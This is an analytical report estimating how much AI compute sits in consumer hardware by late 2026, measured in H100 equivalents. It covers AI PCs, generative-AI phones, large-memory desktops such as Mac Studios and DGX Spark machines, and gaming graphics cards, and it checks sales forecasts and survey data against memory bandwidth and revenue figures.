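HP's sales agree well with Gartner's estimate. AI PCs passed 25 percent of HP's shipments in the third quarter of its 2025 fiscal year, according to Counterpoint, and Gartner's figures imply about 24 percent for all manufacturers other than Apple.

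None of these labels reliably shows whether a machine can run a useful model. Apple rates the NPU in its M4 chip at 38 TOPS, just short of Microsoft's cutoff, but a Mac's graphics unit runs large models better than most Copilot+ PCs can. Allan (2026) reported in *Microsoft might be trimming AI excesses, but make no mistake* that some Copilot+ features would come to PCs that have a fast enough Nvidia graphics card and no NPU.

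### What counts as a generative AI phone

Phones have had neural processors for longer than PCs, so a definition like Gartner's would include almost every recent model. Apple's first, in the 2017 iPhones, performed 0.6 trillion operations a second, about a sixtieth of the speed of a recent one. Research firms therefore count "generative AI" (GenAI) smartphones, which can run text- or image-generating models on the device itself. IDC counts phones whose NPU reaches at least 30 TOPS on 8-bit numbers.

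According to Counterpoint Research's *GenAI Smartphone Share to Rise to 45% of Global Shipments in 2026* (2026), generative AI capability has become standard in phones that cost more than $400 wholesale, but the extra memory needed to hold a model's weights keeps it from spreading to cheaper ones. Counterpoint estimated that GenAI phones rose from 36 percent of shipments in 2025 to 45 percent in 2026.

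Estimates of the phone total behind these percentages also differ. Counterpoint expected 1.08 billion phones in 2026, 13.9 percent fewer than the year before, which implies about 1.25 billion in 2025. Futuresource Consulting's *AI is Trading the Cloud for Your Pocket* gives around 1.5 billion for 2025. A 36 percent share would be 452 million GenAI phones on Counterpoint's total and 540 million on Futuresource's, a difference larger than the year's sales of AI PCs.

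TechNave's *Smartphones with gen-AI capable chipsets account for 35% of the market* reported Counterpoint's estimate that the number of phones with chips capable of generative AI rose 74 percent in 2025, which implies about 260 million in 2024. Apple made 46 percent of the 2025 phones, and Qualcomm's chips were in another 35 percent.

### How the forecasts have fared

Forecasts for AI PCs have been too high. In September 2024 Gartner expected 114.2 million of them in 2025, or 43 percent of all PCs. In August 2025 it cut the forecast by almost a third, to 77.8 million, or 31 percent of all PCs, blaming tariffs and buyers' uncertainty. It had also overestimated 2024 with only a few months of the year left. It predicted 43 million, but later put the figure at 38.1 million.

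The October 2025 figure of 31 percent was still an estimate. The PC market was also larger than the total of about 251 million implied by Gartner's August figures. If the 31 percent share was right, manufacturers shipped 83.8 million AI PCs in 2025. If Gartner's August figure for AI PC units was right instead, the share was about 29 percent.

The forecast for 2026 failed sooner. In August 2025 Gartner expected 143.1 million AI PCs in 2026, 55 percent of the total. By February 2026, as memory prices rose steeply, Gartner (2026) no longer expected AI PCs to reach 50 percent until 2028, and it expected total PC shipments to fall 10.4 percent. If the market is 242 million PCs and fewer than half are AI PCs, there will be fewer than 121 million AI PCs. Later reports suggest an even smaller market. In *Global PC Shipments Plunge 21% in Q3 2026*, Kang (2026) expected the decline to deepen to 27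 percent in the fourth quarter.

Counterpoint was more optimistic about the share of AI-advanced PCs. It forecast that they would reach about 59 percent of shipments in 2026, with 52 percent more units than in 2025. A rise in share from 39 percent in 2025 to 59 percent would by itself increase units by 51 percent, so the forecast implies that the total market would hardly change. Even if Counterpoint was right about the share, a market of 242 million PCs would include about 143 million AI-advanced PCs, rather than the 160 million that its growth rate implies.

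The memory shortage could raise or lower the AI share. Gartner argued that higher prices would slow adoption. But TechSpot's *PC shipments are falling, but manufacturers are making more money* (2026) reported that manufacturers were putting their scarce memory into expensive machines, many of them AI PCs. It also quoted HP's finance chief as saying that the AI share of HP's shipments had risen, though HP gave no figure. About 40 percent, roughly halfway between Gartner's 31 percent and the postponed 50 percent, seems a reasonable working value for 2026, but it could easily be off by ten points.

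Longer-range forecasts from before the shortage need similar caution. TechInsights' *AI Notebook PC Forecast*, from early 2024, predicted that 95 percent of laptops sold in 2029, or 230.5 million, would have an NPU. The share is plausible because chipmakers now put NPUs in nearly all their new laptop chips. But the forecast implies total laptop sales of about 243 million in 2029, as many as the whole PC market of 2026, including desktops.

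GenAI phones have spread faster than expected. DT Next's *Installed base of GenAI smartphones to exceed 1 billion globally by 2028* reported an earlier Counterpoint forecast that GenAI phones would make up over 54 percent of shipments in 2028. By June 2026 Counterpoint expected 52 percent as early as 2027. Applying the five-year curve to Counterpoint's figures gives about 706 million GenAI phones in use at the end of 2025 and 1.18 billion at the end of 2026, so the installed base passes a billion two years earlier than forecast.

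Demand for AI probably had little to do with this growth. Counterpoint observed that GenAI has not given consumers a compelling reason to upgrade. People who buy expensive phones get the hardware whether they want it or not, so the count rises as they replace their old ones. Sales of cheap phones have fallen the most, which also raises the AI share. On Counterpoint's figures, the number of GenAI phones sold grew only about 8 percent in 2026, even though their share of sales rose by a quarter. *Global smartphone shipments fall 14% as brands launch more 5G models* (Chien, 2026) reports a decline in total shipments over the first three quarters that matches Counterpoint's forecast for the year.

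### How fast the processors have improved

The makers' own ratings show a sudden jump in laptop NPUs around 2024:

| Chips | Rated NPU speed in TOPS, by generation |
|---|---|
| Apple, Macs | M1 (2020) 11; M2 (2022) 16; M3 (2023) 18; M4 (2024) 38 |
| Apple, iPhones | A16 (2022) 17; A17 Pro (2023) 35; A18 (2024) 35 |
| Intel, laptops | Meteor Lake (2023) 11; Lunar Lake (2024) 48; Panther Lake (2026) 50 |
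| AMD, laptops | Ryzen 7040 (2023) 10; Ryzen 8040 (2024) 16; Ryzen AI 300 (2024) 50; Ryzen AI 400 (2026) 60 |
| Qualcomm, laptops | Snapdragon X Elite (2024) 45; Snapdragon X2 Elite (2026) 80 |

Intel's rating rose more than fourfold in one generation and then by only 4 percent in the next. AMD's tripled and then rose by a fifth. Microsoft announced its 40-TOPS requirement in 2024, and both companies seem to have designed their chips to exceed it by some margin. Extrapolating from the 2024 jump would therefore give implausibly high forecasts. Part of Apple's jump may reflect a change in measurement, since reviewers suspected that the company had switched from quoting speeds for 16-bit numbers to speeds for 8-bit ones.

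Phone chips are harder to follow because Qualcomm and MediaTek often advertise a percentage gain over the previous chip instead of a speed. Qualcomm advertised a 37 percent gain for the NPU in its 2025 flagship, the Snapdragon 8 Elite Gen 5, and MediaTek advertised up to 80 percent faster prompt reading for its 2024 Dimensity 9400. Futuresource Consulting estimates in *New Futuresource CE analysis tracks edge AI’s silicon trajectory to 2030* that phone NPUs typically get around 30 percent faster each year, and that the fastest now reach up to 100 TOPS. The firm expects phone NPUs to be almost three times as fast by 2030, which is consistent with four years of 30 percent growth.

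Phones in use improve more slowly than flagships. If sales are steady, speeds grow 30 percent a year and people keep phones for five years on average, the average phone in use is a little under 60 percent as fast as a new one. Cheaper models widen the gap.

Futuresource has also estimated how much compute one person might carry. Simon Forrest, who leads its work on core technology, told TechRadar for *The 1000 TOPS consumer* that a combined total above 1,000 TOPS would be feasible but not common in 2030. He expected an average of 450 to 550 TOPS for someone with a phone, a laptop, a smartwatch, smart glasses and perhaps one more wearable.

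Few people own all of those. A flagship phone with nearly 300 TOPS would alone supply more than half of the average, so the estimate seems to describe buyers of expensive new devices. It cannot be a world average. If even one billion people carried 500 TOPS each, they would hold about 250 million H100e, roughly nine times the 2026 subtotal at the end of this section.

### Why an NPU delivers less than its rating

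The neural processor (NPU) shares its memory bandwidth with the rest of the chip. Since that bandwidth usually limits how fast a laptop generates text with a language model, adding an NPU barely raises the speed, though it may save battery power.

Apple's measurements fit this account. In June 2024 the company reported that an iPhone 15 Pro generated 30 tokens a second with a model of about 3 billion weights, stored at an average of 3.5 bits each. The weights occupy 1.3 GB and the phone reads about 51 GB a second, so memory bandwidth limits it to about 39 tokens a second. Its 35-TOPS NPU could do the arithmetic for more than 5,000 tokens a second, so generating 30 used only about 0.5 percent of its rated speed. Reading the user's prompt, which depends more on arithmetic, was much faster at 0.6 milliseconds per token and used about 10 trillion operations a second, or 29 percent of the rating.

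Microsoft's early results were further from the rated speed. In May 2024 it described Phi Silica, a model of 3.3 billion weights for Copilot+ PCs. The NPU read prompts at about 650 tokens a second while drawing 1.5 watts. This works out to around 4 trillion operations a second, about a tenth of a 45-TOPS chip's rating. The ordinary processor, not the NPU, then wrote the answer at about 27 tokens a second. Both companies tested models they had tuned for their own products, and a downloaded model run without such tuning would probably do worse.

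Developers usually have to convert a model separately for each company's NPUs, because Apple, Qualcomm, Intel and AMD each supply their own tools. The popular programs for running open-weight models at home were first built for ordinary processors and graphics cards, and many of their users never use the NPU. Gartner expected the situation to improve quickly, with 40 percent of software vendors prioritizing AI features on the PC by the end of 2026, up from 2 percent in 2024.

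Many phones don't have enough memory to run a model with 8 billion weights, however fast their NPUs are. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 GB, about as much as a phone with 8 GB can spare alongside the operating system and other apps. Cheap phones with 4 or 6 GB cannot hold it. Counterpoint reported in June 2026 that manufacturers were reducing the memory in their basic phones, so this problem has been getting worse.

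### Subtotal for phones and laptops

The subtotal includes phones in Counterpoint's GenAI class, most of which have at least 8 GB of memory, and PCs with an NPU of any speed. It is for the end of 2026 and uses the five-year survival curve.

For PCs, a 40 percent share of 242 million shipments adds 97 million machines to the 137 million older ones still in use, for a total of about 233 million after rounding. Assuming their NPUs average 15 TOPS in 2023 machines, 25 in 2024, 30 in 2025 and 40 in 2026, they total 7.5 billion TOPS, or 3.8 million H100e. For phones, the central value is 1.18 billion devices at 40 TOPS. That rating is close to that of recent iPhones, though a little higher, because Apple makes nearly half of these phones. The bandwidth figures assume 100 GB a second for a PC and 60 for a phone.

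| | Devices in use | H100e by operations (range) | H100e by bandwidth (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI phones | 1.18 billion | 24 million (20–43) | 21 million (17–33) |
| PCs with an NPU | 233 million | 3.8 million (2.6–6.1) | 7.0 million (4.8–10.9) |
| Total | 1.41 billion | 28 million (23–49) | 28 million (22–43) |

The low end uses the four-year curve, leaves the AI share of PCs at 31 percent in 2026 and assumes slower chips, with 35 TOPS and 50 GB a second per phone. The high end uses Futuresource's larger phone market, Counterpoint's shares for PCs and an average of 60 TOPS per phone. That average is optimistic because iPhones are at 35 TOPS, so the average phone from other makers would need a chip nearly as fast as the fastest of 2025.

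Device lifetimes barely affect the range. Gartner expected PC lifetimes to lengthen by 15 percent for business buyers and 20 percent for consumers by the end of 2026, which would turn a five-year life into nearly six. Switching to the six-year curve raises the number of PCs by less than 2 percent. The speed and number of phones, which supply about six-sevenths of the operations, matter far more.

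Memory requirements also exclude phones first. A task that needs 16 GB rules out almost all of them, which cuts the subtotal measured by operations from 28 million H100e to less than 4 million.

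## Counting desktops and laptops with large unified memory

Almost none of the phones and laptops counted so far can hold the 35 GB model from the earlier examples, but desktops and high-end laptops with 64 GB or more of unified memory can. Far fewer people own these machines. Their makers do not publish sales figures, so any count depends on indirect evidence.

### How unified memory works

A gaming PC keeps the graphics card's memory separate from the main memory, with a slow connection between them. Unified memory is a single pool, so a model can fill nearly all of it, leaving just what the operating system and other programs need.

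The difference in size comes from the type of memory chip. The RTX 5090 uses fast graphics memory, connected to the processor by 512 parallel data wires. Each group of 32 wires serves 2 GB, for a total of 32 GB, and each wire carries 28 billion bits a second, which gives the card a bandwidth of 1,792 GB a second. Nvidia's DGX Spark uses the low-power memory found in phones and thin laptops. It has 256 wires, and each group of 32 serves 16 GB, for a total of 128 GB, four times as much as the card. But each wire carries only about 8.5 billion bits a second, so its bandwidth is 273 GB a second, about 15 percent of the card's.

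Adding wires raises the bandwidth but requires a bigger, more expensive chip. Apple's top desktop chip has about four times as many wires as the Spark's and reads 1,200 GB a second.

Low-power memory is also much cheaper than the HBM on data-center accelerators. *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (Voltgrid News, 2026) surveyed American online stores on November 28, and the cheapest 128 GB machine cost about $27 per gigabyte for the whole computer. At Nvidia's average price of $25,000, an H100 costs about $310 per gigabyte.

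### Mixture-of-experts models

A large, slow memory is a poor match for a dense model because the machine must read every weight for each token. A *mixture-of-experts* model divides most of its weights into groups called experts, and a small part of the model picks a few of them for each token. The machine must store all the weights but reads only some of them for each token.

*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a talk by the founder of a company that helps customers run AI on their own hardware, describes GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model that has 744 billion weights and uses 40 billion of them per token. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 372 GB, and generating each token requires reading about 20 GB from memory. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory could run it at no more than 60 tokens a second. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its weights for every token, would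 be limited to about three. Holding GLM 5.2 would take five H100s or twelve RTX 5090s.

Smaller mixture-of-experts models suit the 128 GB machines. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion weights but uses only about 5 billion per token. It occupies 60 GB at 4 bits per weight, and the DGX Spark's bandwidth would allow about 109 tokens a second, compared with fewer than five for a dense model of the same size.

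Gaming PCs can benefit from the same design. If an RTX 5090 holds half of gpt-oss-120b and the PC's main memory holds the rest, the card has to fetch about 1.25 GB per token over its 64 GB-a-second connection. This limits it to about 50 tokens a second, only about half the Spark's speed. With GLM 5.2, the PC would need about 340 GB of main memory, more than ordinary PCs support.

Better small models could also reduce the need for large memory. Osman compares two models from China's Alibaba. Qwen 3.5 has 397 billion weights and uses 17 billion of them per token, while the newer Qwen 3.6 has 27 billion and uses all of them. He reports that the smaller model beats the larger one, though the written version of his talk adds that the larger one still wins several tests of knowledge and reasoning. At 4 bits per weight, the smaller model needs 13.5 GB, which fits on many gaming cards, while the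 larger one needs about 199 GB.

Osman predicts that a model as capable as GLM 5.2 will run on a single RTX 5090 by late 2027. He cites a study of 51 open models which found that the number of weights needed for a given test score halved about every three and a half months. Shrinking GLM 5.2's 372 GB to the 5090's 32 GB takes about three and a half halvings, or roughly a year at that pace, so his 18-month forecast allows for some slowing. The study covered standard tests of base models and provides little evidence about long tasks in which a model uses tools. If he is right, many more existing machines will be able to run such a model.

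### The machines on sale in late 2026

Apple, Nvidia and AMD design the chips for nearly all of these computers. The table's last column gives the highest speed each machine's bandwidth allows with the dense 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits.

| Machine | Most memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) | US price | Limit in tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac mini, M6 | 32 | 170 | from $899 | does not fit |
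| Mac mini, M5 Pro | 64 | 307 | from $1,699 | 9 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Max | 128 | 614 | from $2,499 | 18 |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | 512 | 1,200 | from $5,499; $22,299 with 512 GB | 34 |
| DGX Spark and similar (128 GB) | 128 | 273 | $5,999 to $7,901 | 8 |
| RTX Spark desktops (128 GB) | 128 | about 273 | $5,999.99 to $7,590 | 8 |
| GMKtec EVO-X2, AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 128 | 256 | $3,499.99 | 7 |

Macs at their starting prices have much less memory than the maximum. Apple (2026), which announced the current Mac Studio in August, says users can link several to hold a larger model, and that four run models up to three times as fast as one. Four with 512 GB each would cost about $89,000. The Mac mini is at the cheap end of the range. WiFi HiFi gives the memory and bandwidth of the M5 Pro version, and OWC's *Apple Updates Mac mini Lineup with M5 Pro and New M6 Chips*, a blog post by a seller of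 Mac accessories, gives those of the M6. The M6 seems fast enough for models of 12 to 14 billion weights, although OWC considers it too slow. With 14 billion weights at 4 bits each, it can generate at most about 24 tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

Nvidia sells the DGX Spark for AI development, and companies such as Dell and ASUS build similar machines around the same chip, the GB10. Nvidia launched a newer chip for Windows PCs, the RTX Spark, in laptops in October 2026. *NVIDIA RTX Spark Compact Desktops Out Now* (Walker, 2026) announced the desktops a month later. The RTX Spark has the same number of processor and graphics cores as the GB10 and the same one-petaflop rating, so the table assumes the same bandwidth. Voltgrid News found that Dell's GB10 machine costs only $311 more than its RTX Spark machine when both have 128 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage.

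AMD's Ryzen AI Max chips, code-named Strix Halo, go mostly into small desktops from lesser-known makers. These desktops process prompts more slowly than the DGX Spark but cost much less. The chips' successor, the Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 495, supports 192 GB of unified memory. According to Tom's Hardware, AMD calls it the first PC processor of its type that can run a 300-billion-weight model locally. That is plausible, since such a model would need 150 GB at 4 bits per weight. Beelink sells a 128 GB desktop with the new chip for $4,799.

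Published speeds need checking against memory bandwidth. *How Desktop AI Hubs Could Deflect Over 56.23 TWh* (Blanchard and Burke, 2026), from the research firm Futurum, gives the DGX Spark about 59 tokens a second on compressed models of 20 to 70 billion weights. At that speed, the Spark can read at most 4.6 GB per token, or about 9 billion weights at 4 bits. The result must come from a mixture-of-experts model, because a dense model with 20 billion weights could not exceed about 27 tokens a second. The same report puts prompt reading at about 3,600 tokens a second. Apple reports prompt speeds only relative to its older machines, and rates the M5 Ultra at up to four times the speed of the M3 Ultra, thanks to new circuits for neural networks in the graphics unit.

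### What changed during 2026

These machines need more memory than any other consumer computer, so the memory shortage affected them early. Nvidia raised the DGX Spark's price from $3,999 to $4,699 in February 2026, citing memory supply (NVIDIA, *2/23/2026 Price Change Announcement*, 2026). In October it introduced a 64 GB version for $4,999 (Kampman, *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, 2026). That was $1,000 more than the 128 GB version had cost a year earlier.

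Prices of AMD-based desktops also rose. In *Nvidia GB10-powered DGX Spark with 128 GB LPDDR5X memory*, Saha (2026) reported that GMKtec's EVO-X2 with 128 GB of memory and 2 TB of storage cost $2,700 on Amazon in February. GMKtec's own store charged $3,649.99 for the same configuration in November, about 35 percent more, though part of the difference may be due to comparing two stores.

Apple both withdrew products and raised prices. It stopped selling the 512 GB Mac Studio in March and postponed the new model because of memory supply, according to MacRumors' *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Could Launch in 2026* (2026). In the spring it also dropped the $599 Mac mini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Just Raised the Mac Mini's Starting Price* (2026). The cheapest Mac mini now costs 50 percent more. 9to5Mac reported that the Mac Studio's starting price rose from $1,999 to $2,499, and the new model kept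 the higher price, according to Thurrott's *Apple’s Mac Studio is Being Refreshed With M5 Ultra and M5 Max*.

The Mac Studio's 512 GB option returned in October at $22,299, $15,500 more than the same machine with 96 GB, according to *Apple reveals pricing for Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* (Miller, 2026). The extra memory costs about $37 per gigabyte. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* calculated that this was 3.9 times the 2025 rate. Apple had also tested a 768 GB version but did not launch it.

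### Estimating how many people have bought

The count includes desktops, and laptops such as the larger MacBook Pros, with at least 64 GB of unified memory that the GPU can use. The 64 GB threshold is twice the memory of an RTX 5090.

Company revenue can set an upper limit. Apple's Mac revenue was about $33.7 billion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, and it shipped 24.8 million Macs in that calendar year, so the average Mac brought in about $1,360. Suppose a large-memory Mac brings in $3,500 and any other Mac $1,200. If *f* is the share of Macs with large memory, then

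3,500*f* + 1,200(1 − *f*) = 1,360,

which gives *f* = 7 percent. If the other Macs bring in $1,300 on average, *f* falls to less than 3 percent. The method is too sensitive to that guess to give a precise answer, but it makes a share of 10 or 15 percent unlikely. The estimates below use 0.5, 2 and 5 percent. With sales of 24 million Macs a year since 2022 and the five-year survival curve, about 107 million Macs from those years are still in use, which gives 0.5, 2.2 and 5.4 million large-memory machines.

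Nvidia includes the DGX Spark in its professional visualization segment, which had revenue of $601 million in the quarter that ended in July 2025. The Spark went on sale that October. Segment revenue was $760 million in the quarter that included the launch and about $1.3 billion in the next, for a total of roughly $880 million more than if it had stayed at July's level. If all of that increase came from Sparks at $3,500 each, Nvidia sold about 250,000 in the first three and a half months. The true number was probably lower, because the segment also includes workstation graphics cards, which were selling well too. But Nvidia earns less than the full price when Dell or ASUS builds the machine, so the same revenue could represent more machines. At 250,000 every three and a half months, sales would pass one million by the end of 2026, which is the high estimate for GB10 and RTX Spark machines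 together. The middle and low estimates of 400,000 and 150,000 are judgments.

Revenue is much less useful for estimating AMD's sales, because AMD reports Ryzen AI Max chips together with all its other PC processors. Analysts' estimates of PC shipments by brand don't help much either, since they usually group small makers such as GMKtec and Beelink under "others". The range of 100,000 to one million, with a central estimate of 300,000, is therefore a guess.

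Production orders reported by journalists or analysts set another upper limit on sales, because a maker cannot sell more machines than it has chips for. Actual sales may be lower, since some chips fail testing or sit in warehouses, and an order for one chip may cover several products. Delivery delays are weaker evidence, because a product can sell out during a memory shortage if its maker built few units. The repeated Mac mini sellouts that Blanchard and Burke take as a sign of a growing market for home AI may reflect limited supply.

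To convert these counts to H100e, we assume the average large-memory Mac has 80 GB of memory and reads it at 450 GB a second, an Nvidia machine has 128 GB and reads it at 273 GB a second, and an AMD machine has 96 GB and reads it at 256 GB a second.

| In use at the end of 2026, millions | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macs with at least 64 GB | 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Nvidia GB10 and RTX Spark machines | 0.15 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
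| AMD Ryzen AI Max machines | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| All machines | 0.8 | 2.9 | 7.4 |
| H100e by memory capacity | 0.9 | 3.2 | 8.2 |
| H100e by bandwidth | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.88 |

The high total is about nine times the low one, and the Macs account for most of the difference. Measured by bandwidth, the middle estimate is about 1 percent of the 28 million H100e in phones and NPU-equipped PCs. Adding the two figures would count some machines twice, because the PC total already includes recent Macs, at 100 GB a second each. The overlap is at most about 85,000 H100e.

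Few of these machines could hold the largest open models. If 1% of large-memory Macs have 512 GB, about 22,000 could run GLM 5.2.

### Futurum's 86 million home machines

Blanchard and Burke describe a future in which 86 million American homes, roughly the number of single-family homes in the United States, have an "AI hub", a small desktop like the DGX Spark that runs models for the household's other devices. The report's title gives the date as 2035. They call their numbers illustrative scenarios and say they are not sales projections. The report names no commissioning client, but Futurum discloses that it works or has worked for many technology companies, including those the report mentions. The recommendations are addressed to companies that might sell such hubs.

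In the main scenario, each hub works for eight hours a day at 140 watts and idles at 28 watts for the rest. Blanchard and Burke conclude that the hubs would replace 56.2 terawatt-hours of data-center electricity use a year while consuming 49.2 themselves. They get the first figure by multiplying the 35.2 terawatt-hours the hubs use while working by 1.6, to account for cooling and other overhead in data centers. But 1.6 is the top of their range of 1.1 to 1.6. At 1.1, the hubs would replace only 38.7 terawatt-hours, less than they consume. Blanchard and Burke also assume that a data center uses as much electricity per task as a home machine, although accelerators are far more efficient when they serve many users at once.

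The scenario would also require sales far above today's. Blanchard and Burke expect home hubs to reach the market around 2028 to 2030. For American households to have 86 million by 2035, they would have to buy 12 to 17 million a year. Apple sells about 25 million Macs of all kinds a year worldwide, and the middle estimates put worldwide sales of Nvidia and AMD machines of this type at about 700,000 so far.

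Prices would have to fall a long way. Blanchard and Burke estimate that a household with heavy use could save $400 to $1,000 a year in fees for online AI services. A DGX Spark, at the $4,500 they give, would take 4.5 to 11 years to pay for itself. ASUS's version, which was listed at $5,999 in November but out of stock, would take 6 to 15. Blanchard and Burke acknowledge that cost is a barrier and suggest that utilities could lease the hubs to households.

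If all 86 million hubs existed and matched today's DGX Spark, they would add about 11 million H100e by operations and 7 million by bandwidth. Both figures are less than half of what GenAI phones already hold. By memory capacity, the hubs would add about 138 million H100e, and each hub could hold a model far too large for any phone.

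## Counting gaming graphics cards

A gaming graphics card can do far more AI work than a phone or a laptop's NPU. An RTX 5090 has roughly half the speed and memory bandwidth of an H100, and even the cheap RTX 5060 is almost four times as fast as a 40-TOPS NPU. The main weakness of gaming cards is memory, since a model has to fit in 8 to 32 GB, while the newer data-center B200 has 192 GB.

Jon Peddie Research, which tracks the graphics market, sells its estimate of the number of cards in use as part of a $3,000 report. A free estimate can start from the firm's published shipment totals, or from a monthly survey by Valve, which runs the online game store Steam. The two methods' estimates differ by about a factor of two.

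The counts include cards with at least 8 GB of memory from Nvidia's RTX series, which began in 2018, or from AMD's RX 6000 series and later. Older cards can run small models too, but slowly.

### Counting from shipments

Industry statistics list desktop graphics cards as *add-in boards*. Peddie (2026), in *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter*, put shipments at 44.8 million in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026. Shipments in the second quarter of 2026 were 12.5 million, the highest since early 2022 according to TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back*. If the other two quarters of 2026 average 10.7 million, the year's total will be about 45 million.

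The firm's earlier quarterly reports add up to roughly 35 million boards in 2024, 31 million in 2023, 38 million in 2022, 49 million in 2021 and 42 million in 2020. With the five-year survival curve used for phones and PCs, about 212 million of the boards sold since 2020 will still be in use at the end of 2026. The four-year curve gives 179 million and the six-year curve gives 241 million.

Many of those boards are too old or too small to qualify. On Steam, about 77 percent of identifiable desktop cards meet the cutoff, and those that do average 0.103 H100e by operations. Applying both figures to the 212 million boards gives 163 million qualifying cards with a total of 16.8 million H100e. The shorter and longer lifetimes give 14 million and 19 million H100e.

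This method probably overstates the number of cards that people use for gaming. Shipments include cards in warehouses, in drawers, and in office workstations that never run a game. Cryptocurrency miners also bought many cards in 2021 and ran them around the clock, so those may have worn out sooner. But graphics cards are easy to resell, and a second owner may keep one for years after the first upgrades. A survival curve based on PCs could therefore underestimate how long graphics cards stay in use.

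The count also leaves out laptops, because their graphics chips do not come on add-in boards. The firm's broader count fell 5.0 percent from a year earlier, according to *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026). But that count also includes the modest graphics units inside ordinary processors, so it is a poor guide to gaming hardware.

### Counting from Steam

Each month, Valve asks a sample of Steam users to let it record their hardware, and publishes the share of PCs with each graphics card. Multiplying a card's share by the number of active gaming PCs gives the number of those cards in use.

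The number of PCs is the least certain part of this calculation. Steam had 132 million monthly active users in 2021, the last year for which Valve published a figure. The peak number of people online at once rose from about 27 million at the end of that year to more than 41 million in 2025. If monthly users grew as fast, Steam would now have about 200 million. The calculation uses 165 million, about midway between the two figures. It assumes one PC per user, though some users have two and many players in internet cafés share one.

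The Steam Hardware Survey has become erratic. Its sample changes with the number of Chinese users who take part, and their PCs differ from those elsewhere. Club386's *Valve’s latest Steam Hardware Survey is massively out of whack* reported that the share of users with Steam set to Simplified Chinese rose by 30.74 points in February 2026, and described the results as clearly wrong. In September the share rose by less, from 24.0 to 31.4 percent, and the RTX 5070 rose from 3.56 to 5.86 percent of PCs (Steam, 2026).

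The latest survey, for November, looks steadier. TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* noted that the language mix barely moved. The RTX 5070 was the most common card, at 3.68 percent, followed by the much older RTX 3060, at 3.57 percent. Both are close to their August shares of 3.56 and 3.76 percent, respectively, which come from subtracting September's changes from September's shares. The August shares, which cover about a hundred models, are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the November mix.

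### Why the survey's memory table is unreliable

Valve also publishes the share of PCs with each amount of graphics memory. In November, 35.01 percent had 8 GB, 20.81 percent had 12 GB, 17.07 percent had 16 GB and 2.32 percent had 24 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026).

These shares moved too much during 2026 to be trusted. The 16 GB share rose from 8.13 percent in November 2025 (Steam, 2025) to 27.21 percent in September 2026, then fell by more than nine points in a single month, although the shares of individual cards barely changed. TechPowerUp suspected a reporting bug, which Valve had not confirmed. In August, Lilly (2026) had already warned in *Why Steam's 16GB VRAM Milestone Tells Only Part Of The GPU Story* that the apparent rise of 16 GB cards might be a data anomaly. Valve had tried to fix misreported memory earlier in the year.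 Notebookcheck reported that the fix also made Steam record only the graphics processor with the most memory in PCs that have several.

The 24 GB row of the memory table shows the size of the error. September's list names three cards with 24 GB: the RTX 4090, the RTX 3090 and AMD's RX 7900 XTX. Together they account for 1.39 percent of PCs, but the memory table gives 5.50 percent. A year earlier the two figures were much closer, at 1.77 and 2.20 percent.

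Sorting the individual models by memory size avoids most of the problem, but Nvidia and AMD sell some cards in two memory sizes under one name. TweakTown's *GeForce RTX 5070 hits new milestone* covers a survey that does not separate the 8 GB and 16 GB versions of the RTX 5060 Ti. The RTX 4060 Ti and AMD's RX 9060 XT have the same ambiguity. Assigning half of each card's share to each size gives a 16 GB share of 8.1 percent for November 2025, almost exactly the share in Valve's table before the problem began.

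The same method gives 10.6 percent for August 2026, well below November's 17 percent, so the count of 16 GB cards that follows may be too low.

### Why the two counts disagree

At 165 million PCs, the August shares imply about 95 million qualifying cards, 80 million in desktops and 15 million in laptops. Together they hold about 9.2 million H100e, measured by operations. The total is 7.3 million with 132 million PCs and 11.1 million with 200 million. Adding the laptops to the shipment count gives 17.7 million H100e, nearly twice the central Steam figure.

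Retirement rates cannot explain the gap, because it also appears among cards too new to have worn out. In August 2026, 15.2 percent of Steam desktops and laptops had cards from the generations that Nvidia and AMD launched in early 2025, excluding Nvidia's laptop chips. That is about 25 million cards. Manufacturers shipped about 68 million boards between January 2025 and June 2026. Even if a third of those were older models, about 45 million were from the new generations, and the 25 million on Steam are little more than half of that.

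Nvidia's revenue supports the higher count. Its gaming business brought in about $16 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, and its current cards list for about $4,400 per H100e. If Nvidia received the full list price, that revenue would correspond to 3.6 million H100e in a year. Card makers and shops take a share, so Nvidia receives much less and the true figure must be higher. If Nvidia received half the list price, the figure would be about 7 million.

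The Steam count implies only about 2 million H100e a year from the same generation, laptops included. Either far more than 165 million PCs run Steam each month or, more likely, many cards are in machines that rarely run it. Some players use only other companies' game launchers, particularly in China, and some buyers want a card for video editing, engineering or AI. AMD's revenue is a less useful check because its gaming segment, which brought in about $3.9 billion in 2025, also includes chips for Sony's and Microsoft's consoles.

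Steam's count is therefore best treated as a lower bound and the shipment count as an approximate upper bound. Multiplying the Steam figures by 1.5 gives a total about halfway between them.

### The total by memory class

The table sorts the August models into five classes. Each class's H100e figure is an average over its models, weighted by their shares on Steam. Speed estimates for laptop chips are rougher, because each laptop maker sets its own power limit.

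| Memory | Share of Steam PCs | Cards on Steam, millions | Cards after scaling, millions | H100e per card, by operations | Total H100e by operations, millions | Total H100e by bandwidth, millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 11 GB | 31.5% | 52 | 78 | 0.065 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 12 GB | 13.5% | 22 | 33 | 0.10 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 16 to 20 GB | 10.9% | 18 | 27 | 0.15 | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| 24 GB | 1.5% | 2.5 | 3.7 | 0.23 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
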